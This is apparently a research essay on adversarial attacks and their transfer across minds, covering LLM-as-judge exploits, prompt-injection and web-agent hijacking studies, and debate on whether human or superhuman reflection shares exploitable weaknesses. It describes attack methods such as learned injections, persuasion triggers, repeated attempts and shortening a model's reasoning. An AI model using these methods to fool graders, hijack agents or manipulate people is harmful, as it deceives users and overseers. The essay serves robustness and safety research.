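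The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes a weakness in grading models to their tendency to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they are given. That would fit one of Zhao and colleagues' results. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of general questions.

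Reasoning was an unreliable defence. The researchers asked graders to think step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Qwen2.5 72B's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B version's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. If a grader errs by solving the problem itself, more reasoning may just lead it to solve the problem more thoroughly and then approve its own solution.

Retraining the graders worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The retrained graders almost never accepted the ten empty answers, none of which were among the new examples, and they graded ordinary answers about as well as before. But the test used a fixed set of answers, so new attacks might still succeed, as they did against the repaired KataGo.

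### Attacks on newer models

Both studies predate the models of 2026. More recent tests suggest that old attacks often stop working in their original form, but that the kind of weakness behind them persists.

In *Heads of Security* (October 2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues tested several models with prompt injection. A standard set of fixed injections never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but an attacker that learned by trial and error against Luna succeeded 36% of the time. That attacker's injections worked 87% of the time on gpt-oss 20B, a small open reasoning model, while injections developed on gpt-oss 20B worked on Luna only 1% of the time.

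Among web agents, as in earlier jailbreak tests, attacks that work on harder models tend to work on easier ones too. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. The attacks that broke the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that broke the weaker ones, so the weaknesses that remain as models improve may be the most widely shared. The triggers that succeeded most universally were social proof and consistency, two tactics that salespeople use on people.

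Reasoning has had mixed effects on robustness in 2026. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly more vulnerable to the altered photographs described earlier. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference texts that happened to contain instruction-like sentences. Larger models could be less robust than smaller ones. Explicit reasoning made the distraction worse in most model designs and helped only in large models that use a fraction of their weights for each token.

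Anthropic's newest models had improved on some of these weaknesses by September, but not all. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but also reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Neither result isolates the effect of thinking.

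### Thinking for longer and noticing a trick

A model can reason about an input for many more steps without ever considering that somebody might have designed it to mislead. In Rajeev and colleagues' study, R1 solved a geometry problem correctly in 2,346 tokens. With a suggested answer added, it wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into a contradiction, went back to the suggestion, took it as evidence and adopted it. By contrast, in one of Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, o1 considered obeying the attacker's demand for a particular answer, noticed that the demand was inside the block it had to ignore, and solved the problem correctly.

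*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning vision-language models mentioned irrelevant objects in pictures more often than the models they were built from, and often used those objects to support a wrong answer. Mentioning a distraction is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognized it as irrelevant.

Attackers can also interfere with a model's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues got o1-mini to think less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview mostly resisted. They also found that, at all but the lowest thinking level, attacks succeeded more often when a model thought for unusually long than in typical cases. Some of those long chains of thought seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. Harder cases could cause both the long chains and the failures, but the length of a chain doesn't measure its quality.

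An experiment could separate the ability to reject a trick from the tendency to check for one by giving a model the same thinking time with and without a general warning that the input may contain a trick. If the warning helps a lot, the model could already reject the trick but wasn't checking for it. If longer thinking without a warning closes the gap, the model is starting to check for tricks unprompted.

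### Removing a weakness or raising its price

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against a model that reasons briefly, but almost never when the model reasons for longer. Either the weakness is gone, or the attacker now needs a better version of the attack. To tell which, researchers have to increase the attacker's effort and see whether the success rate rises again.

Shilov and colleagues tested a defence that limits the attention a model pays to untrusted text. Attackers who could not see the weights succeeded at most 10% of the time on gpt-oss 20B, down from 97%. An attacker with the weights could still reach a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computing. Repeated attempts also help attackers. VentureBeat reports that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time in one setting where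 the model operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%, so some targets were much harder than others, and a few may have been impossible to attack successfully.

To show that reflection removes a shared weakness, researchers would need an attack that works on several unrelated models when they think briefly. They would let the same models think for longer, with no warning in the prompt, and have attackers develop new versions of the attack against them. The success rate would have to stay close to the rate for harmless added text, even as the attackers' budget grew a hundredfold or more. If the success rate rose and the new versions again transferred between the models, reflection would not have removed the weakness.

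The arithmetic tests on o1 come closest to a positive result, because the success rate of the repeated-example attack approached zero at every level of effort tested. But the prompt had told the model which text to ignore. When attackers could feed in numbers directly in place of words, some of these attacks still worked at the longest thinking times in the experiment.

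## The argument from shared exploits to human and superhuman reflection

Nobody has tested universal or transferable attacks on a group of people who deliberate for years, or on a mind far more capable than any of them. Claims that such minds would share exploitable weaknesses rest on an analogy with the systems researchers have attacked. AI safety researchers have argued about that analogy since at least 2018.

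### Are human values like a trained network?

A classifier learns its judgement from examples, works well on pictures like those it learned from, and fails on pictures built to mislead it. People also got their values from a kind of learning process. Evolution supplied some dispositions, upbringing and experience shaped the rest, and nobody checked in advance how the resulting values would handle unfamiliar situations. Defenders of the analogy see no reason why human values should be exempt from the same kind of failure.

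Critics of the analogy agree that people sometimes judge badly. The analogy adds a guess about how common the bad cases are. Human judgement could fail only in rare circumstances, like a good program with a few bugs, or it could work only in the small region of situations that people have lived through and give nearly arbitrary answers everywhere else. Classifiers look more like the second possibility, since nearly every photograph has a slightly altered version that an ordinary classifier gets wrong.

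If human values are like that, an AI could set off a failure without anyone intending harm. Suppose it searches through many options for the one that a person would rate highest. Each rating is the option's real value plus an error in the person's judgement, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of ten options will have an average error and an average real value of about 1.1 each. For the best-rated of a million, both averages are about 3.4. The wider search picks out larger errors, but it is still worth doing because it also finds better options.

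The search goes wrong if a few options have errors far larger than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one option in 100,000 comes with an argument so persuasive that it adds 20 to anyone's rating. A search through ten options will almost certainly miss such options, while a search through a million will almost certainly choose one, mainly because of the argument. A system that sincerely tries to find out what someone most wants could therefore end up searching for adversarial examples against that person's judgement.

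Deliberate manipulation raises a further problem, because an attacker can measure success more easily than a defender can. The attacker can check whether the target has accepted the conclusion, but the defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. People who are sure of their values can block every message that might change those values, but this doesn't work for people who hope to improve their values, because helpful messages arrive through the same channel as manipulation.

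A critic of the analogy asked how a person's values could be wrong, since a photograph has a correct label but values are themselves the standard by which people judge things. One answer is that people apply their values to their beliefs about the world, which can be mistaken. A charity that achieves nothing may still make donors feel they have helped, much as a faint texture may lead a classifier to mislabel a photograph.

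Another argument was that the worry defeats itself, because people are safe if they can recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem has no solution if they can't. This dilemma holds only if everyone who might check has the same blind spot. An error that one mind can't detect may be obvious to another. KataGo misjudged its ring even when it examined a billion positions, while an amateur could see the mistake at once. Transfer experiments address whether different minds share the same blind spots.

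### Explicit reasoning as a safeguard

The main objection to the analogy is that people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, so they should be able to notice suspicious inputs. The critic who raised it accepted that quick moral intuitions would probably go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but thought this was much less obvious for careful reasoning. Human reasoning has worked in settings very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it learned from.

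The reply was that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and even medium run. With enough time and friendly discussion it might converge on correct judgements, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at such reasoning. Explicit reasoning might also have its own adversarial examples, namely false arguments that persuade nearly everyone who follows them.

The persuasion experiments haven't turned up an argument like that, but their searches were too narrow for this to be more than mild reassurance.

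Defenders of the analogy think people have one real safety mechanism. Intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. Someone who reads a proof that 1 equals 2 may not find the hidden division by zero, but they will not give up arithmetic. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as happens when people want a conclusion to be true, or if one is so confident that it overrides the other. People who notice their confusion also still have to work out what to do next. On this view, the mechanism stops most human manipulators most of the time, though cults and some mass political movements got past it, and a much more powerful search for exploits might get past it routinely.

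How well reasoning can check intuition depends on whether the same inputs fool both. Suppose 1% of misleading arguments fool a person's intuition and 1% fool their reasoning. If the failures are independent, one misleading argument in 10,000 gets past both. If half of the arguments that fool intuition also fool reasoning, one in 200 gets past both.

Defenders who combine several image classifiers have the same problem, because an attack that transfers between the networks will fool the combination too. How much protection the combination gives depends on how different the networks are. Attacks rarely transferred between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one at a small perturbation budget, so two such networks could be useful checks on each other. A language model's written reasoning and its answer come from the same weights, so the reasoning is a poor check on the answer.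 Human intuition and reasoning also share a brain, and nobody has measured how often the same argument fools both.

### Does transfer count against hidden triggers?

An extreme version of the worry comes from science fiction, in which a pattern of light takes control of anyone who watches it for long enough. People who take the idea seriously point out that light causes neural activity, which causes behaviour. They argue that the brain is a vast network of connections that nobody designed to be secure, so some pattern probably exists that would put it in any state an attacker chose.

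Transfer seems to be evidence against this. If adversarial examples existed only because a large network is complicated enough that some input will happen to exploit it, each network would have its own, and an attack on one wouldn't work on another. Complexity alone can't explain why the same input works on networks with very different designs and training data. The cause has to be something that any learner picks up when it becomes good at interpreting what it sees. Such an input should then look more meaningful to people, and people are less likely to have arbitrary triggers.

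Nakkiran's image classifiers give a rough idea of how strong this inference is. Attacks that he built to exploit one network's peculiarities worked on a new network 0.8% of the time, and standard attacks worked 52.1% of the time. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be of either kind. If it transfers, the chance that it is the standard kind is

$$\frac{0.521}{0.521+0.008} \approx 98\%.$$

If an attack fails to transfer, the chance that it exploits a peculiarity of the original network rises only from 50% to about 67%. One successful transfer is therefore much more informative than one failure, at least between networks as similar as these.

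But the inference covers only attacks that transfer. A mind could still have private triggers, and the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues built mostly worked only on the models they were built on. An attacker who had a working copy of one person's brain might find something similar for that person. Transfer makes it unlikely that an attacker could find an arbitrary pattern on machines, or on one person, that then controls everybody.

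An input that transfers between networks also does not always mean something to people, as Dujmović and colleagues found when they tested fooling images. Networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same real pattern in the data even when people can't see it. Images built with adversarially trained networks fit the argument much better because people also saw the shapes in them.

The defenders replied that a trigger can be meaningful and still dangerous. They cited cults, advertising and hypnosis, which work through ordinary channels yet get people to do things they would otherwise reject. The critic answered that these involve much more than a pattern on a screen. A cult responds to its members' behaviour and controls most of what they see and hear for a long time, and its members can pass on its methods because the methods need little precision. Hypnosis requires the subject to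 understand and go along with instructions, and it wears off. An advertisement affects people about as much as seeing its contents in real life would.

The two sides also disagreed about how directly sight can drive behaviour. By one estimate quoted in the discussion, the eyes send the brain about 8 million bits per second, which would give an attacker plenty of room to influence behaviour. The critic thought that most of this passes through a narrow stage where the brain decides what the thing looks like, and that only the result affects what people choose to do. The effect of an arbitrary pattern should also change with the viewer, their mood and the viewing angle.

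Flashing lights that cause seizures in some people are a partial exception, because their effect on the brain doesn't depend on anything like meaning. But the disruption is general, and nobody can use them to make someone believe or choose a particular thing.

The critic's position is convincing against arbitrary triggers, but it does not rule out more ordinary exploits. KataGo's way of judging groups and the word associations that Wallace and colleagues exploited both reflected real regularities. A human equivalent would be a rule of thumb that people everywhere rely on, such as trusting a speaker who makes many specific claims. An attacker could satisfy such a rule without deserving the trust. An input that did this would look reasonable, so it would be harder to notice than flashing lights.

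### Questions that could derail an ideal deliberation

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on idealised human reflection. In one thought experiment, a careful researcher receives a question, splits it into smaller questions and passes them to copies of themself, who can do the same. The original researcher then combines the answers. This tree of copies should reach the conclusion the researcher would have reached with almost unlimited time. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to approximate such a tree with trained models.

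A copy in the tree might come across an adversarial question, meaning one that makes it abandon its original goals, such as a question containing an unusually convincing ideological argument or a credible threat against the researcher. That copy could then slip misleading answers into the work of the copies above it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), written by members of the team that attacked KataGo, describes the same risk, in which one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. The paper also identifies an advantage of the tree, which is that the model has a reason to avoid asking itself questions that are likely to make it fail, whereas a model that learns by maximising a score has a reason to seek out whatever fools the scorer. However, a model that knows itself well is also well placed to exploit its own weaknesses.

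Such questions could exist without a deliberation ever meeting one. There are so many possible short texts that some of them probably would change a thoughtful reader's goals. Human thinkers have come up with few such texts over thousands of years, which is some evidence that a deliberation by human methods would rarely meet one. This evidence doesn't apply to a program that searches through all possible texts or proofs, because it would find ones that human thinkers never reach. An outside attacker could also hide a trap in an innocent-looking message, and the deliberation would trigger it while working through the details.

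Each proposed defence has a drawback. The copies could follow a rulebook that forbids unrestricted computer searches and certain topics, but political and moral questions are among the topics most likely to be forbidden, and long reflection is supposed to make progress on them. Limiting messages to perhaps six common words would make it hard for a persuasive argument to spread, but far more copies would be needed to do the same work. A second set of copies could read the first set's notes for signs of trouble, but this would roughly double the computing.

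One participant in the discussion thought that adversarial examples were the wrong model for these failures, because the rare bad input may never turn up if nobody is searching for ways to mislead the deliberators. The greater danger would be a self-reinforcing pattern of thought that can persist without an adversary. If something moves the group slightly away from it, the group's ordinary habits bring it back. Such a pattern would probably look like an exaggerated form of normal human behaviour, such as a group treating doubt as disloyalty.

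A simple model shows why recovery matters as much as resistance. Suppose a group that is thinking well has a chance $p$ of falling into a serious error each month, and a group in error has a chance $q$ of finding its way out. In the long run, the share of time it spends in error is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If a group has a probability $p$ of falling into an error in each period and a probability $q$ of correcting it, then with $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 10%, the group is in error 9% of the time in the long run. If the error discourages criticism and $q$ falls to 0.1%, the group is in error 91% of the time, although it is no easier to mislead than before. Most transfer experiments record whether an attack succeeds and then stop, so they measure something like $p$ and provide hardly any evidence about $q$.

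### How many minds have researchers tested?

An attack that defeats 20 language models looks like strong evidence about minds in general, but the models are close relatives. Statisticians who survey clusters of similar people, such as members of the same household, have a standard correction for this. If $k$ observations all correlate with one another at $\rho$, they carry as much information about the wider average as

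$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

This calculation assumes that each model is one draw from a wider population of minds, that every pair of models is equally correlated, and that the aim is to estimate an average for that population, such as the share of minds a given attack would defeat. A correlation of 0.8 means that about four fifths of the variation among minds lies between families and the rest within them.

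The 0.8 is an invented figure for how much one model's result tells us about another's, relative to all possible minds. Nobody can measure this, because nobody has a sample of minds in general. The correlations of 0.78 to 0.81 between separate training runs in the experiment with 150 models happen to be close to 0.8, but they measure how similarly two models responded to thousands of prompts.

A family of models, however large, counts as at most $1/\rho$ independent minds, which is 1.25 here. Growing the family from 20 models to a million would add almost nothing. Two unrelated families of ten models each would count as about 2.4 independent minds, so an attack that works on two very different kinds of mind can be better evidence than one that works on a hundred similar models.

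Suppose all 20 models fall for an attack, and that beforehand every possible share of vulnerable minds seemed equally likely. If the models were independent, the chance that the next mind also falls for it would be 21/22, or about 95%. If they count as only 1.2 independent minds, the chance is roughly 69%, not far above the 50% that the starting assumption gives before any test. That assumption is also too generous for most attacks, since few inputs would mislead half of all possible minds.

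Researchers can measure how correlated models' errors are by having the models judge questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On average, the errors of two models correlated at 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous judgements were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem.

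The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the formula's assumption of equal correlation was not exactly true. A method without that assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16. For human annotators, Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges on the three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This suggests people's errors are more varied than the models'. But the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The test therefore can't detect a weakness that all people share, which is the kind that matters most for this argument.

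Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are together worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Likewise, thousands of human participants can establish a great deal about human beings, but they are limited evidence about all possible minds because they belong to one species with one evolutionary history. Language models trained on human writing are not independent of that species either.

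### What protects a mind that can reflect

Most of the attacks in these experiments succeeded against a target that had very few of the defences people take for granted. The table lists six of these defences and shows whether two kinds of reflective reasoner would have each one.

| Protection | A long deliberation among people | A superhuman mind that can be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no copy to practise on | Yes, but they can build an imitation | No, once a copy gets out |
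| Attackers get few retries | Mostly | Only if the copies share what happens to them |
| Attackers have no gradients | Yes | Not against anyone with the weights |
| It remembers past deceptions | Yes, with good records | Possible, depending on its design |
| It can consult others | Yes | Yes, but mainly its own copies |
| Its members differ | Within the limits of one species | Not if they are exact copies |

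An attacker with a copy of its target can make failed attempts without the target learning of them, as the Go adversary did against a frozen copy of KataGo. Nobody can copy a group of people, but an attacker could train a model on records of their discussions and practise on that, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did with people's simple choices. Such a model would be easier to build if the group published all its discussions.

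A mind that runs on a computer has no such protection if someone steals or lawfully obtains its weights. Copying also helps the defender, because the mind could attack its own copies and repair the weaknesses it found. But such repair has limits. Nine rounds of it made new attacks on KataGo harder but did not end them.

Retries can turn a small chance of success into a large one. An argument that persuades a careful listener one time in a thousand has about a 63% chance of persuading at least one of a thousand independent listeners. A committee, however, would dismiss someone who kept repeating the same pitch. A mind that can be copied could resemble either the committee or the independent listeners. It resembles the listeners if an attacker can start a new conversation with a fresh copy each time, because no copy will know about the other attempts.

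Gradients show how each small change to an input would affect the output, which makes the search for an attack efficient. Nobody can calculate them for a brain. This protects people better against hidden patterns in images than against arguments, because attackers have never needed gradients to find a good argument. The Go adversary was also trained without its victim's gradients. Anyone who held a superhuman mind's weights, including the mind itself, could calculate its gradients.

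Memory would have helped KataGo, and people who keep records can recognise an old trick in a new form and teach others about it. But a mind that learns can also absorb a false belief and carry it into later judgements, whereas a frozen network returns to its earlier state. In the model of errors above, memory can raise or lower the chance of recovery, depending on whether the group remembers that it was deceived or only the conclusion it was led to.

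Consultation helps if the adviser doesn't have the same weakness and hasn't heard the same misleading message. Human groups often fail to meet the second condition because their members pass persuasive arguments around. A copyable mind could keep one copy isolated and ask it whether a sudden change of view in the others seemed reasonable. People do something similar when they consult a friend who hasn't met the salesman trying to persuade them. But if the isolated copy has to examine the argument, it will probably fall for it too. For exact copies, $\rho$ is close to 1, so the formula gives about one effective adviser however many copies there are.

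Training new advisers would only partly solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges that differed only in their training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Switching models therefore reduced the correlation by only about a third. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. If errors become more alike as models improve, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, a panel of very capable advisers might be less independent than one of weaker advisers.

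Ability alone doesn't supply the missing protections. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considered it possible that even superintelligent systems would never become robust to attack. In 2023 it estimated a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem, even if a solution only had to stop attackers from causing a catastrophe in practice. It also suggested that a system able to improve itself might fix its own flaws, which classifiers can't do, and that people might have adversarial examples too, but ones that are harder to find.

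A group of people who reflect for a long time is more varied than a set of copies, and it can become more varied by bringing in people from other traditions or keeping subgroups apart for a while. But it can only include a member that doesn't share human evolution by consulting a machine. Today's language models are a poor choice because they learned from human writing. A program like KataGo, which learned only from its own games, would be a better source of unfamiliar mistakes, but it can only play Go.
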